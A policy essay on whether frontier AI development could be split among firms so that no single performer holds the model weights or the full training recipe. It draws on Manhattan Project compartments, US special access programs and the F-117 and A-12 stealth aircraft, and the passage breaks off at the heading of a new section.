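# Compartmentalizing frontier AI work so that no single performer holds a complete capability

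## What is to be divided, and among whom

Compartmentalization means dividing secret work so that participants know only what their own job requires. Armies, intelligence agencies and weapons programs rely on it, and the best-known case is the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. Since 2024 several people in and around the US government have proposed a comparable effort for frontier AI, the most capable AI models of the day. Private firms would probably do much of the work. Could a sponsor divide that work among firms, laboratories and teams so that none of them can build or run the finished model alone?

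Suppose a restaurant chain has a secret sauce and doesn't want any supplier to be able to make it. It hires one firm to blend the dry spices and another to cook the liquid base. Each is a *performer*, a firm, laboratory or team that carries out part of a project under contract or assignment. A few people in the chain's own kitchen mix the two parts and bottle the result. They are the *integrator*, whoever assembles the performers' parts into a working whole and so has a view across all of them. The spice recipe is a *compartment*, a body of information open only to people named on its access list, whatever their general clearance (their standing permission to handle secrets). The chain may trust its finance director with the payroll and the merger plans, but the director isn't on the recipe's access list and so doesn't see it. This follows the *need-to-know* rule that people see only the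 information their jobs require.

A restaurant loses little by selling bottles of its secret sauce, because the buyer doesn't get the recipe and each bottle runs out. A finished AI model is a computer file, so anyone who has a copy can keep using it without knowing how it was made.

### How a frontier model gets made

The work starts with data. Engineers gather web pages, books, code, examples written by paid experts and text generated by other models. They remove duplicates and junk, then decide how much of each kind to keep. The result is a training set of trillions of word fragments. The lab's data team normally sees all of it, while an outside vendor sees only the part it sold. Since much of the raw material is public, the valuable secret is often how the lab filters and mixes it.

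Meanwhile, researchers work on the architecture (the layout of the model's internal calculations) and the training code. They use published research and the results of many small experiments to produce a design, a list of settings, and software that spreads one training job over thousands of chips. Most *algorithmic insights* come from this stage. RAND, an American research organization, uses this term for a technique or piece of design know-how that materially improves an AI system. The number of people who see these insights varies by lab. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, complained in his 2024 essays Situational Awareness that thousands of people across the labs had access to the most important secrets. He guessed that only dozens of people at any one lab needed the implementation details of a particular breakthrough.

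Pretraining, the long first training on broad data, requires the training set, the code and an enormous amount of chip time. The software has the model predict the next fragment of a text, measures the error, and adjusts the model's *weights*, the numbers it learns in training, to reduce that error. After weeks or months, this produces a base model that holds a great deal of information but is not yet much use as an assistant. The training team monitors the run. If the machines are in another company's data center, that company houses the weights too.

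Post-training then shapes the model's skills and behaviour. It takes the base weights and produces new ones, using example answers, human ratings and tasks that a computer can mark, such as writing a program that runs. Post-training researchers see most of this, and the vendors who write the tasks can infer a good deal about what the lab wants to teach the model.

Evaluators give the model questions and tasks and produce scores, transcripts and judgments about dangerous abilities. Some work for the lab and some outside it, and for many tests they need only the model's answers. In the last stage, serving, the operator loads copies of the weights onto machines that take users' requests and return outputs. Customers see the outputs, but whoever runs the machines has the weights on site, which is why Aschenbrenner wanted the same intense security for data centers that serve a model as for those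 that train it.

Very few of these people need the weights file. Sella Nevo, lead author of a RAND report on protecting weights, says in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) that most work in the labs would not require direct read access to the full model's weights. That's encouraging for anyone who wants to divide the work, but people without that access may still know a great deal about how to make another such model.

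### The recipe and the model

A *complete capability* is everything needed either to run a frontier model at full ability or to build one without major further research. A performer might come away with the *model* or the *recipe*. The model is the weights, which need only ordinary code and enough chips to run. The recipe is the knowledge of how to build a model: the insights, the data mixture, the code, the settings and the memory of what failed.

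The recipe and the model leak in different ways. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a proposal from the firm Gladstone AI, draws on interviews with current and former researchers at frontier labs. The researchers generally believed that some single insights could let a rival train frontier models ten times more efficiently, and that one expert could explain such an insight to another in ten minutes. In the proposal's hypothetical example, a model that costs $10 billion to train with open methods might cost $1 billion with stolen ones. Nobody can pass on a model in conversation, since its weights may fill terabytes, but a person with unrestricted access can easily make a copy that is as good as the original.

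Estimates differ on how much a model's weights are worth without the recipe for training it. In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought that stealing the weights of GPT-4, then a leading OpenAI model, would do little for China without the recipe. He expected this to change once a model could do AI research, because a thief could then use copies of it to develop the next model. Harris and Harris valued weights more highly. They argued that if a rival steals them, the victim loses its lead in pretraining or falls behind, since the rival also has its own discoveries and an unspent budget. They still thought code and training techniques could matter just as much until AI systems do most of the research. Stolen weights also don't come with chips, so a victim with more chips may get better results from the same model by letting it compute for longer.

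Dividing the work can protect the recipe for a model but leave the model itself exposed, or the reverse. Suppose a project splits its research among five teams, none of which knows more than a fifth of the recipe, and then puts the finished weights on one firm's servers. That firm can run the model and train it further without understanding how anyone made it. If the project instead splits the weights across several firms but lets researchers at all of them read the training code, no firm has a usable file. But a researcher who leaves for a rival with enough data and chips can help build a new model. Anyone checking a promise that no performer holds the complete capability therefore needs to check who has access to both the recipe and the model.

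### Three threats

Dividing the work limits what an outsider can steal by breaking into one performer, because a thief who enters a firm holding a fifth of the work gets only that fifth. But every added performer brings another network and another staff to target, and the attacker can pick the weakest. The most capable espionage organizations have upwards of 1,000 staff, according to AI Frontiers, and can hack a network, recruit employees and tamper with hardware in one operation lasting years. Division is worthwhile against such attackers only if the pieces have little value separately, which is not true of an insight that cuts training costs tenfold.

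An insider may leak. Aschenbrenner worried that a Chinese lab could offer $100 million to someone with all the secrets in their head. Harris and Harris described governments that pressure researchers through relatives abroad. They also interviewed a former OpenAI researcher who knew of a flaw that, by his account, would have let any employee take weights off the company's servers undetected. Need-to-know suits this threat well because it limits what one person can betray. The limit fails if several insiders pool what they know, and anyone who works for the integrator can still betray a great deal.

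Finally, a performer may use the capability for itself, to make a profit, gain political power or race ahead without the project. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, listed developers misusing their own model among the risks and wanted response plans for "internal power grabs". Harris and Harris asked for something like the nuclear chain of command, so that no person or small group could wield the technology unchecked. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, compared the heads of AI companies with an American president who has sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, because in both cases one individual makes a decision that may harm millions.

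Vetting and access lists do little against a performer of this kind, because its own management writes the lists and pays the guards. Another party with different interests could stop it by holding a piece it needs. This is much harder to arrange than good security inside one company.

### Who has proposed such projects

Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for secrecy in the labs. He estimated that better algorithms were roughly tripling the efficiency of training each year, so a two-year lead would be worth about ten times the computing power, and a four-year lead about a hundred times. He thought US export controls on chips raised Chinese labs' computing costs perhaps threefold, and concluded that America was losing more through carelessness than it gained from the controls. His remedies included security clearances, isolated data centers, sealed facilities for researchers and "rigid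 information siloing", all with government help. He argued that even if these measures slowed research, working at 90 percent speed with the secrets kept was better than working at full speed with everything stolen. A longer lead would also leave more time to make the systems safe.

The argument depends on rivals not finding the same insights themselves. Harris and Harris took DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, as evidence of how valuable such secrets are, because its V3 model combined three fairly simple techniques for a more than tenfold gain in efficiency. But DeepSeek worked these techniques out and then published them, which is also evidence that American secrecy can't keep every important technique from China.

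The idea of a national project got official backing in November 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made it the first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). Citing competition with China, the Commission recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it described as AI at least as good as humans across all cognitive domains. It wanted multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data center companies "and others", and a "DX rating", which gives a defense project first call on scarce supplies. The recommendation included nothing about secrecy or compartments, leaving open how the contractors would keep anything from one another.

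The 2025 proposals gave more detail on design. Harris and Harris interviewed more than 100 specialists and favoured a partnership under the Department of Energy, in which the government would supervise and private labs would supply the expertise. They chose this arrangement because most of the officials and security specialists they asked doubted that the government could run the work day to day. Hastings-Woodhouse took no position on whether centralization was wise, but proposed safeguards in case it happened, including a board with binding authority over the training of new models. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, rejected a secret program altogether in favour of a public one like Apollo. They argued that the knowledge had spread too far since 2017 for anyone to keep it secret.

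A project with many contractors faces a harder problem than a secretive lab does. Compartments inside one company limit what its employees know, but the company still holds everything, as intended. If a dozen companies share the same work, each has its own security, its own investors and its own reasons to want the missing parts, and some of them compete with one another. The sauce analogy fails here, because a spice blender has probably never cooked the base. An AI lab that receives half of a training recipe employs people who have written whole ones, and may well guess the rest. Such a lab also has its own frontier model already, so the most a sponsor can hope to withhold from it is the *next* capability.

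### Where matters stand in late 2026

The US government has a large AI effort with many performers, though it is not a secret race to AGI. The executive order that launched the Genesis Mission (Federal Register, 2025) called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) describes its aim as using AI to double scientific productivity within a decade. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that eleven partners, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits. But their consortium exists to pool expertise, which is close to the opposite of compartmentalization.

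Commentators disagree about whether the government should take control at all. Ackerman (2026) argues for public ownership in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, while the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues against government control. AI Futures' *AI 2040* describes a scenario in which all AI research is public rather than secret.

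The closest thing to a compartment so far comes from cryptography. In December 2026 the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on the subject. According to Faisal's (2026) summary of that report, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the agency wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinates closely with it. VandeHei (2026) wrote in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that one fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal the results. He added that it was unclear whether all the labs had paused. Even a lab that fully complied would isolate only one line of research and would still hold its complete models.

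## Compartments in the Manhattan Project

General Leslie Groves, an Army engineer, took charge of the Manhattan Project in the autumn of 1942. Two years later it employed more than 160,000 people (Goldberg 1995, *Big Science*), and very few of them needed to know how a bomb worked. Groves's rule was that each person should know "everything he needed to know to do his job and nothing else". According to *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official history from the National Counterintelligence Center, he said the rule kept secrets and also made people stick to their own work when they might have preferred to follow their curiosity.

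Before Groves took over, the civilian committee that ran uranium research from June 1940 required strict compartments in its research groups. The Army extended them to almost everything else, including factories and purchasing. Its regulations called for supervisors to organize staff into small teams, each working on its own phase of the job, and barred the teams from inspecting or discussing one another's work. Officials divided the blueprints of the production plants so that no one person could learn much from them. Equipment makers had to manufacture an item in one place and assemble it in another, and plant managers spread orders for raw materials over several suppliers to hide what the materials were for.

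A performer could do an essential job without knowing what it was for. In an interview held by the oral-history archive Voices of the Manhattan Project, Groves recalled giving the bomb's detonators to the ordinary explosives department of the chemical company DuPont as a merely confidential task. By his figures, DuPont's improvements cut the chance that a bad detonator would spoil the bomb from 1 in 300 to 1 in 30,000.

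### Who knew what

Much of the separation in the Manhattan Project was geographic. Oak Ridge, Tennessee, enriched uranium by raising its share of uranium-235, the rare form that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Hanford, Washington, made plutonium, the other bomb material, in reactors that a laboratory at the University of Chicago had helped design. Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed and built the bomb.

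Most plant workers knew only about the activity at their own site, and they generally didn't know what their plant made. At Oak Ridge's electromagnetic plant, which separated uranium with giant magnets, officials gave the staff a plausible but false account of the process and the product. Bill Wilcox, a chemist there, worked with uranium every day but could refer to it only as "Tuballoy", under threat of imprisonment, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *William J. Wilcox, Jr.'s Interview (2006)*. Many people learned what they had been working on from radio reports of the bombing of Hiroshima, writes Gosling (2010) in *The Manhattan Project*, the Department of Energy's short history. But the managers needed some people to see more. An Oak Ridge engineer told Voices of the Manhattan Project about a team of seven who went around the whole plant looking for ways to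 improve the process.

Written agreements controlled what information the sites could share. In June 1943 Groves negotiated one with Arthur Compton, who headed the Chicago laboratory, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who headed Los Alamos. The two laboratories could exchange only information that would help the work at both. The agreement named the people who could exchange it and required them to use formal reports, secret letters or visits. It barred any exchange of information about production reactors, weapons or schedules. For the most sensitive matters, Oppenheimer or a designated group leader had to travel to Chicago. Anyone who wanted to go beyond the agreement had to ask Groves or his district engineer. Today's special access programs still use lists of named people.

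Inside Los Alamos the scientists talked freely about the whole bomb. Richard Feynman, who arrived in 1943 with a new doctorate, recalls in his memoir *Los Alamos From Below* that in the first weeks the physicist Robert Serber explained everything the theorists had worked out so far at the one blackboard they had. Oppenheimer later held regular colloquia for the scientific staff, despite Groves's misgivings.

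The reason for the exception became plain in the summer of 1944. The laboratory had planned to set off plutonium by firing one piece into another with a kind of gun, but it found that one form of plutonium in the reactor product would start the reaction too early. The only known alternative was implosion, in which explosives on all sides squeeze the metal inward. Within two weeks, by Goldberg's account, Oppenheimer and Groves had reorganized the laboratory around implosion. One measurement in nuclear physics had changed the work of the explosives experts, the metalworkers and the theorists, and it's hard to see how people who knew only their own part could have responded so fast.

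Groves gave up compartments inside Los Alamos but kept strong barriers between the laboratory and the outside world. The site was isolated and under military administration, and censors read the mail. It was also not open by the standards of a university. Edward Condon, a prominent physicist from Westinghouse, left after a month and complained that the security policy meant working "with three hands tied behind your back".

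### The costs

Leo Szilard, the physicist who had first pressed the American government to study a bomb, told a congressional committee after the war that the United States could have had the bomb eighteen months earlier without compartments. He said they had kept scientists from realizing that uranium-235, the material made at Oak Ridge, could be produced in sufficient quantity.

That would mean early 1944, when the electromagnetic plant had produced about 200 grams of partly enriched uranium. For a bomb to be ready by then, the plants would have had to be ordered around mid-1941, more than a year before Groves arrived. Most of the delay Szilard described therefore happened under the civilian committee. The delay also has another explanation. Goldberg writes that in May and July 1941 a National Academy of Sciences panel under Compton saw only a slim chance of a weapon. That autumn, after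 its sponsor had added engineers and asked the narrower question of whether a bomb could be built, the panel called one a virtual certainty. Compartments may have contributed to the earlier doubts, but the sponsor had also been asking the wrong question.

Szilard wasn't a neutral witness either. He had wanted scientists to run the project, and he and Groves were hostile to each other. In an interview with Voices of the Manhattan Project, Groves called him "a distinct menace to our success". Szilard also said that compartments had never worked very well because important matters leaked through anyway, which fits poorly with a delay of eighteen months.

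The milder complaints are easier to believe because they came from people who got on with Groves or accepted his reasons. Compton asked in December 1942 for more people who were free of the restrictions. Richard Tolman, Groves's own scientific adviser, worried that the Chicago agreement was too strict. James Franck, a senior chemist and physicist at Chicago, conceded in September 1945 that the officers had to be unrelenting, but thought the country had paid a "stiff price" in wasted talent and lost time. None of them estimated the size of the loss. A story Feynman tells suggests that some time might have been lost because compartments kept out people who could look at a problem afresh. Before Los Alamos opened, he went around the Chicago groups asking each to explain a problem to him, and one of his suggestions solved in half an hour something a group had been stuck on for three months. This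 is only one anecdote, and it reflects well on him.

Thermal diffusion is a better-documented case. Philip Abelson, a physicist working for the Navy, was separating uranium by using a temperature difference across a column of liquid. President Roosevelt had ordered the Navy to stay out of the bomb project, and Navy researchers worked "in isolation from and in competition with" Groves's organization, in the words of the Naval Submarine League. Groves lacked up-to-date information about the work until Oppenheimer wrote to him in late April 1944.

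The news had reached Oppenheimer through unofficial channels. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The S-50 Plant*, Abelson recalls being told to bring a summary of his results to the balcony of the Warner Theatre at eight in the evening, and William Parsons, a naval officer from Los Alamos, met him there. Elsewhere, the museum instead describes a memo to the physicist Edward Teller. Once Groves knew, he quickly ordered a plant at Oak Ridge with 2,142 columns, compared with Abelson's 100, to supply slightly enriched uranium to the electromagnetic plant.

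Secrecy wasn't the only cause of the delay. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the civilian scientists above Groves, had received reports on Abelson's work in the summer of 1942 and judged his method too slow. Reviewers concluded in early 1943 that it couldn't replace gaseous diffusion, which another Oak Ridge plant was to use and which forced uranium gas through a fine barrier. Both judgments were reasonable at the time. But in late summer 1943 the project's leaders decided that gaseous diffusion would only produce partly enriched uranium for the electromagnetic plant to finish, and by 1944 they still had no barrier that worked. Abelson's method, though too weak to make bomb material alone, had become useful as a first step. Only someone who knew about both his progress and Oak Ridge's troubles could see this. If the delay is counted from the late-summer decision to Oppenheimer's letter, it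 lasted about eight months.

Secrecy at Oak Ridge could have killed people. Going Postal's blog post *Richard Phillips Feynman* retells Feynman's story of workers wheeling around large glass containers of uranium dissolved in water. According to Feynman's memoir, Army officers knew roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb required and thought the plant was safe as long as it never held that much. They didn't know that water slows neutrons, the particles that keep a chain reaction going, and that slow neutrons are much better at splitting uranium-235. In water, a small fraction of the amount needed for a bomb can start a chain reaction. The radiation can kill anyone nearby, even though the reaction can't cause an explosion large enough to destroy a city.

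Los Alamos sent Feynman to explain the danger. When officers told him not to inform the staff, he replied, as his superiors had instructed, that Los Alamos couldn't take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff understood the danger. The officers gave way. Feynman told the story as entertainment some thirty years later, so he may have embellished the details. Even so, it shows a weakness in need-to-know, which depends on someone deciding what each job requires. The officers who decided for Oak Ridge didn't know enough physics to see that the staff had to understand how water affects a chain reaction to handle the material safely.

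### Leaks and spies

The Manhattan Project's official history records more than 1,500 cases in which secret information reached unauthorized people, along with about 100 suspected cases of espionage and 200 of sabotage, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*. The leaks were mostly careless talk. Investigators traced one series of alarming sermons about uranium-235 by Southern clergymen to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. The New York Times' *Espionage Threatened the Manhattan Project, Declassified Report Says* (2014) called the hundred espionage cases "confirmed", but the official history calls them "suspected".

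These counts include only what investigators noticed, so they reflect the investigators' diligence at least as much as the project's security. One page of the history, written in 1944, contains a confident claim that prompt action had stopped spies from passing on any substantial information. Aftergood (2014), who writes on government secrecy, points out that the claim was wrong.

Soviet agents got into several laboratories. At Berkeley, where physicists worked on uranium separation, a scientist gave Soviet officials information on reactors and some chemical data. At Chicago, an agent had gathered considerable technical information by April 1944. Security officers discovered both leaks during the war, but they didn't learn about the spying at Los Alamos until late summer 1945. The National Counterintelligence Center judges that the Los Alamos spying was the most useful to the Soviet Union.

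Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist, came to America with the British team. In New York in 1944 he worked on the theory of gaseous diffusion, one of several ways to enrich uranium, and told a Soviet courier about it. That August he moved to Los Alamos and joined the theorists working on implosion, which gave him access to the design of the plutonium bomb. In June 1945 he handed over a detailed description of it.

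Theodore Hall, who arrived at Los Alamos at eighteen, did experiments for the implosion work and told Soviet agents about it in October 1944. A junior physicist there could learn more about the bomb than a manager at Oak Ridge could. Hall was never charged, and his name became public only in the 1990s, after the American government released decoded Soviet cables. David Greenglass, an Army sergeant and machinist, saw much less. He worked in a shop that made molds for the explosive charges and passed on rough sketches of them. Even at Los Alamos, compartments limited what a machinist could betray, but his sketches helped confirm what the physicists had reported.

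A spy at one of the plants could still be valuable if his job cut across compartments. George Koval, a Soviet agent, monitored radiation at Oak Ridge, which gave him a reason to visit many buildings. But information from the other sites generally came together at Los Alamos, because somebody had to make the parts fit. Any project with an integrator has such a place, and a spy gains more by getting into it when the compartments elsewhere work better.

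### Security and control

Groves defended compartments as "the very heart of security" and said that they "greatly improved overall efficiency". Goldberg (1995), in *Groves and the Scientists*, writes that Groves saw the scientists' work as crucial but only one of the project's many critical components. Whatever Groves intended, compartments left the job of fitting those components together, and the power that came with it, largely to him. In his other essay, Goldberg writes that Groves was dismayed by how little discipline or secrecy he found when he first toured the laboratories. Isenstein (1995), in *Who Was the Man Behind the Manhattan Project?*, a profile of Goldberg's research, reports that only Groves and his secretary knew the full scope of the project.

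That last claim goes too far. Bush and Conant knew a great deal, and Roosevelt ordered the briefing of congressional leaders in 1944. But few people knew enough to challenge Groves. His rule that nobody got access "solely by virtue of his commission or official position" applied to members of Congress too. In February 1945 Albert Engel, a congressman who had heard rumors of waste, threatened to hold up the project's funding. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, and John Taber, a fellow congressman, talked him out of it by promising a visit, and five congressmen toured Oak Ridge that May, less than three months before Hiroshima. Gosling calls secrecy "a blessing in disguise" because it let the project's leaders largely ignore ordinary politics. That was an advantage for Groves, but a citizen worried about one person controlling a powerful technology might see it as a drawback.

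The efficiency claim has weaker support. Groves did make people decide faster. He told Voices of the Manhattan Project that he arrived in Chicago one morning to find five proposals for cooling a reactor and had cut them to two by midday, with helium the favorite, though the project later switched to water. That took authority and impatience, and he could have done the same with scientists who knew about the whole project. *Designing the Bomb* records that Los Alamos, the least compartmentalized laboratory, went from its first scientists to a test explosion in 28 months. Los Alamos also had extraordinary staff and almost unlimited priority, so this doesn't prove that openness was faster, but it makes it hard to credit compartments with the project's speed.

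### Why a bomb could be divided

Physicists knew in outline before Los Alamos opened that a uranium bomb had to bring enough uranium-235 together very quickly. Getting the uranium-235 was the hard part. It makes up about one atom in 140 of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest, so no chemical process can separate it. Gosling describes a gaseous diffusion plant of fifty four-story buildings and says that by the end of the war Oak Ridge was using a seventh of the country's electricity. The whole project cost about $2.2 billion. Even so, the Hiroshima bomb used all the uranium-235 separated by then, and there wouldn't have been enough for another until January 1946.

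This separated the bomb's design from its material, and neither was a weapon without the other. Fuchs could carry out a description of the bomb but not the plutonium, and Oak Ridge's operators worked around uranium without knowing how to use it. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the bomb in June 1945 but did not test a close copy until August 1949, after building its own reactors and plants. Stolen material would also be missing from the inventory, and it could be used only once.

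The contractors also helped. DuPont took a fee of one dollar above its costs, promised to leave the bomb business after the war and offered its patents to the government. It was still stung by accusations of profiteering in the First World War and didn't want the capability for itself. CAFE notes that the government owned the bomb, whereas the Genesis Mission has private partners and unsettled commercial terms. A sponsor would be asking an AI lab not to keep the capability that the lab is in business to sell.

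The chips and power stations needed to train AI are its equivalent of Oak Ridge, and someone who steals a training recipe still has to find them. But an AI project produces a file, which a thief can copy without anything going missing, unlike enriched uranium. The rival labs most likely to work on such a project also already have their own facilities for training.

People in Washington still compare AI work to the Manhattan Project. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* argues that the Army could again be the nation's "prime integrator" of science and defense, since it built and guarded the secret cities where the scientists worked. That is a fair account of what the Army did well, but guarding cities matters less for AI because the secret can fit on a few disks.

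Gibbons objects to the analogy on other grounds. She notes that Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, and she thinks such comparisons obscure the source of the danger. A nuclear weapon does harm when a leader launches it, whereas an AI model can do harm long after a company releases it, when many other people use it maliciously. She cites two experts who say nothing in the nuclear field compares to the public release of such a general capability. If she's right, compartments protect an AI project mainly until its sponsor starts giving people access to the model, a stage the Army never had to plan for because it had no customers for the bomb.

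## Special access programs and intelligence compartments

Groves built his compartments largely on his own authority. The US government has since written the practice into law, so a sponsor dividing an AI project today could use existing rules, forms and security officers. The main tool is the *special access program* (SAP), a classified program with stricter access limits than its classification level requires. Even someone with a top secret clearance needs approval from the program's managers to get into a SAP.

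### Who can create a program, and who hears about it

Executive Order 13526, which sets the rules for classified information, normally allows only six officials and their principal deputies to create a SAP: the attorney general, the Director of National Intelligence, and the heads of the State, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments. Unless a statute requires the program, the official must find that specific information faces an exceptional threat and that the ordinary rules for its classification level won't protect it. Officials must also keep the number of programs to an "absolute minimum" and limit access to each to a reasonably small number of people.

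Intelligence agencies have a similar system for *sensitive compartmented information* (SCI), which mainly protects the sources and methods behind their reports. An analyst who is *read in*, or formally admitted, to a compartment for intercepted messages may know nothing about one for satellites. The agencies can still share much of what they learn by rewriting reports to leave out how they learned it. An AI lab does something similar when it sells a model's answers but keeps the training method secret.

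For military programs, Congress added rules in section 119 of the US Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*. A new SAP can't start until the armed services and appropriations committees of both houses have had 30 days' notice. The law also required annual reports on each program's milestones, past spending and expected costs, though a note in the published code lists December 31, 2021, as that requirement's end date.

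Outsiders can learn more about some types of special access program (SAP) than others. Officials may admit that an *acknowledged* SAP exists but keep its details secret, while the existence of an *unacknowledged* SAP is itself classified. The Pentagon must report both types to Congress, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). For a *waived* SAP, the most sensitive type, the Secretary of Defense can leave information out of the reports and give it only to the chair and senior minority member of each defense committee, eight people in total by FAS's count. The Air Force policy directive *AFPD16-7* (2017) also allows access for the committees' staff directors and the corresponding people on the intelligence committees, and for others approved by the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense.

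If an AI project became a waived program, perhaps one or two dozen people in Congress would know what it was building, fewer than the number who were curious about the Manhattan Project when Groves ran it.

### How a contractor works inside one

Suppose a large aircraft firm wants to buy carbon-fiber panels from a small company for a secret airplane. The small company first needs a facility clearance, which means the government has checked its owners, managers and security arrangements. The contract comes with a form that lists what is classified and how to protect it. If the program is unacknowledged, the company can't tell its bank or its other customers what the new work is.

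The aircraft firm then submits a program access request explaining why particular employees need access for their jobs. ClearanceJobs' *Pentagon removes screening questionnaire on special access program* (2021) describes five screening questions that went with the request, and any "yes" led to further investigation. The Pentagon dropped the questions that September for members of Congress, senior White House officials, Senate-confirmed appointees and some committee staff, but not for contractor employees such as the panel company's engineers.

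An engineer who passes vetting gets a briefing, signs a secrecy agreement specific to the program and goes on the access list. She then does the secret work in an approved room, on computers with no connection to the company's ordinary network, and leaves her phone outside. When she changes jobs, a security officer takes her off the list and reminds her that she still can't talk about the work.

A defense agency normally inspects companies that hold classified material. Some SAP contracts are *carve-outs*, in which the program's own security staff inspect part or all of the work instead. This limits how many people know about the work. It also means that the inspectors answer to the program that hired the contractor.

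The panel company needs only dimensions, a material specification and a test that each panel must pass. The aircraft firm can supply all three without sharing a drawing of the whole aircraft or saying what it is for. A SAP can also contain smaller compartments, sub-compartments and projects, as FAS notes, so even people who know the program's name may know only part of what it does. This method works when the sponsor can write a specification precise enough for an outsider to follow, but much frontier AI research is an attempt to find out what the specification should be.

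The Department of Defense has revised this system. Its *Special Access Program Policy* (2024) assigns responsibility for overseeing the programs, and its *Special Access Program Security Manual* (2025) sets the security procedures.

### Two secret aircraft

The F-117, the first operational stealth attack aircraft, is the best example of the system's success. The Air Force gave Lockheed the contract in November 1978, and the first aircraft flew 31 months later. Squadrons trained at night from a remote base in Nevada, and the Air Force didn't acknowledge the aircraft until November 1988, five years after it became operational. Lockheed saved time by using parts from other aircraft, including engines from the F/A-18 and flight controls from the F-16, so suppliers could make much of what Lockheed needed without learning anything about stealth.

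The underlying theory was public. Pyotr Ufimtsev, a Soviet physicist, published a method in Moscow in 1962 for calculating how waves scatter from edges, and the US Air Force translated it. A Lockheed engineer saw that he could use it to predict how well radar would detect an aircraft made of flat panels. The secrets were the fact that the idea worked for aircraft and years of know-how about shapes, coatings and manufacturing. Algorithmic insights in AI may be similar, since a published technique can be of little use until someone knows which version works at large scale.

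The F-117 is weaker evidence for withholding a complete capability from a performer, because Lockheed designed, assembled and tested the whole aircraft. The company didn't use the capability for itself because it had only one lawful customer and no use for stealth aircraft of its own. Neither restraint applies to an AI lab, which can lawfully sell to many customers and has its own uses for a frontier model.

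The Navy's A-12 was to be a stealthy bomber for aircraft carriers. In January 1988 the Navy gave General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas a development contract with a ceiling of about $4.8 billion. In late April 1990 Secretary of Defense Dick Cheney gave Congress a favorable account of the program. About five weeks later the contractors told the Navy that they would exceed the ceiling and miss the schedule by a wide margin. Cheney cancelled the A-12 in January 1991, complaining that nobody could tell him what it would cost.

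Chester Paul Beach, the Navy lawyer who conducted the inquiry, put the main blame not on secrecy but on an "abiding cultural problem" in which people who wanted a program to survive had reasons not to pass on bad news. He reported in November 1990 that cost data had shown signs of serious trouble well before Cheney spoke to Congress, and that a Pentagon analyst had projected an overrun of about $1 billion. Managers had preferred more hopeful figures. The analyst and the managers already had access, so a longer access list wouldn't by itself have got the estimate to Cheney. But a small list leaves few people to question an estimate, and a longer one might have included more people willing to object.

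The two firms that won the A-12 contract made a different complaint about secrecy. They argued in court that the government knew much more about building stealth aircraft than it had shared with them, and that this excused their failure. Their team didn't include Lockheed, which had built the F-117, or Northrop, which was building the B-2, the Air Force's stealth bomber. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that no court could settle the claim without exposing state secrets, and left both sides where they had been before the lawsuit. The case was settled in 2014. Because of this secrecy, no court has established whether compartments between stealth programs helped to ruin the A-12.

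The F-117 and A-12 differed in too many other ways to be a fair test of SAPs. The F-117 used proven parts, while the A-12 had to be stealthy, carry a heavy load and survive landings on a ship, under a contract that penalized anyone who admitted to an overrun. The A-12 is still the more useful warning for an AI sponsor, because the people who know that a lab's training run is failing, or that its model is behaving dangerously, may also have the most to lose by reporting it. Outside safety evaluators could help only if they were given access to the program.

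In February 1994, the Joint Security Commission, which the Pentagon and the Director of Central Intelligence had set up to review security after the Cold War, made a broader criticism. It found that the security system had become too complicated and too expensive. SAPs added their own rules to the ordinary ones, so a contractor working on several programs might have to meet different standards for the same building or employee. The commission recommended common standards and a much simpler classification system. An AI project with a dozen performers could easily recreate the same problem if each compartment's manager wrote separate rules for data centers and staff.

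### Applying the model to an AI lab

The first difficulty is legal, because the executive order covers only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. An insight that a lab's researchers discover with the company's own money doesn't become government information, even if an official finds it alarming. A sponsor could bring future work into a SAP through a contract, but the lab would have to agree, and it would probably ask how the contract would affect what it already knew.

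Foreigners generally can't get a full US security clearance, though the government can give some of them limited access to less sensitive secrets. AI labs employ researchers from all over the world, and a rule that excluded many of them would deprive the project of talent and might send that talent to competitors. The Manhattan Project admitted foreign-born scientists to Los Alamos, including Hans Bethe, a refugee from Germany who ran the theoretical division, and Klaus Fuchs, who turned out to be a spy. Fuchs's case gives some support to a stricter rule, but the Americans Theodore Hall and David Greenglass also spied, and a citizenship rule would not have excluded them.

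Data centers are harder to secure than offices. Building a secure room for twenty engineers is routine, but a frontier training run fills whole buildings with chips, and electricians, network technicians and the chip maker's repair staff need access to them. The sponsor could clear or escort all these workers, or reserve an entire site for secret work. Cloud companies already run isolated data centers for intelligence agencies, so the second option is possible, but reserving one of the largest training sites would take it away from paying customers.

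The biggest difference between a frontier model and a stealth aircraft is that the model has customers. The Air Force could hide 59 airplanes in the desert and choose every pilot, but a lab that spends billions on a model expects to sell access to anyone who will pay. An acknowledged special access program is the closest fit, because the public could know that the model exists while the training methods stay in compartments. That would protect the methods for a time, but not the weights, which are in every data center that serves customers.

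### When the model is the leak

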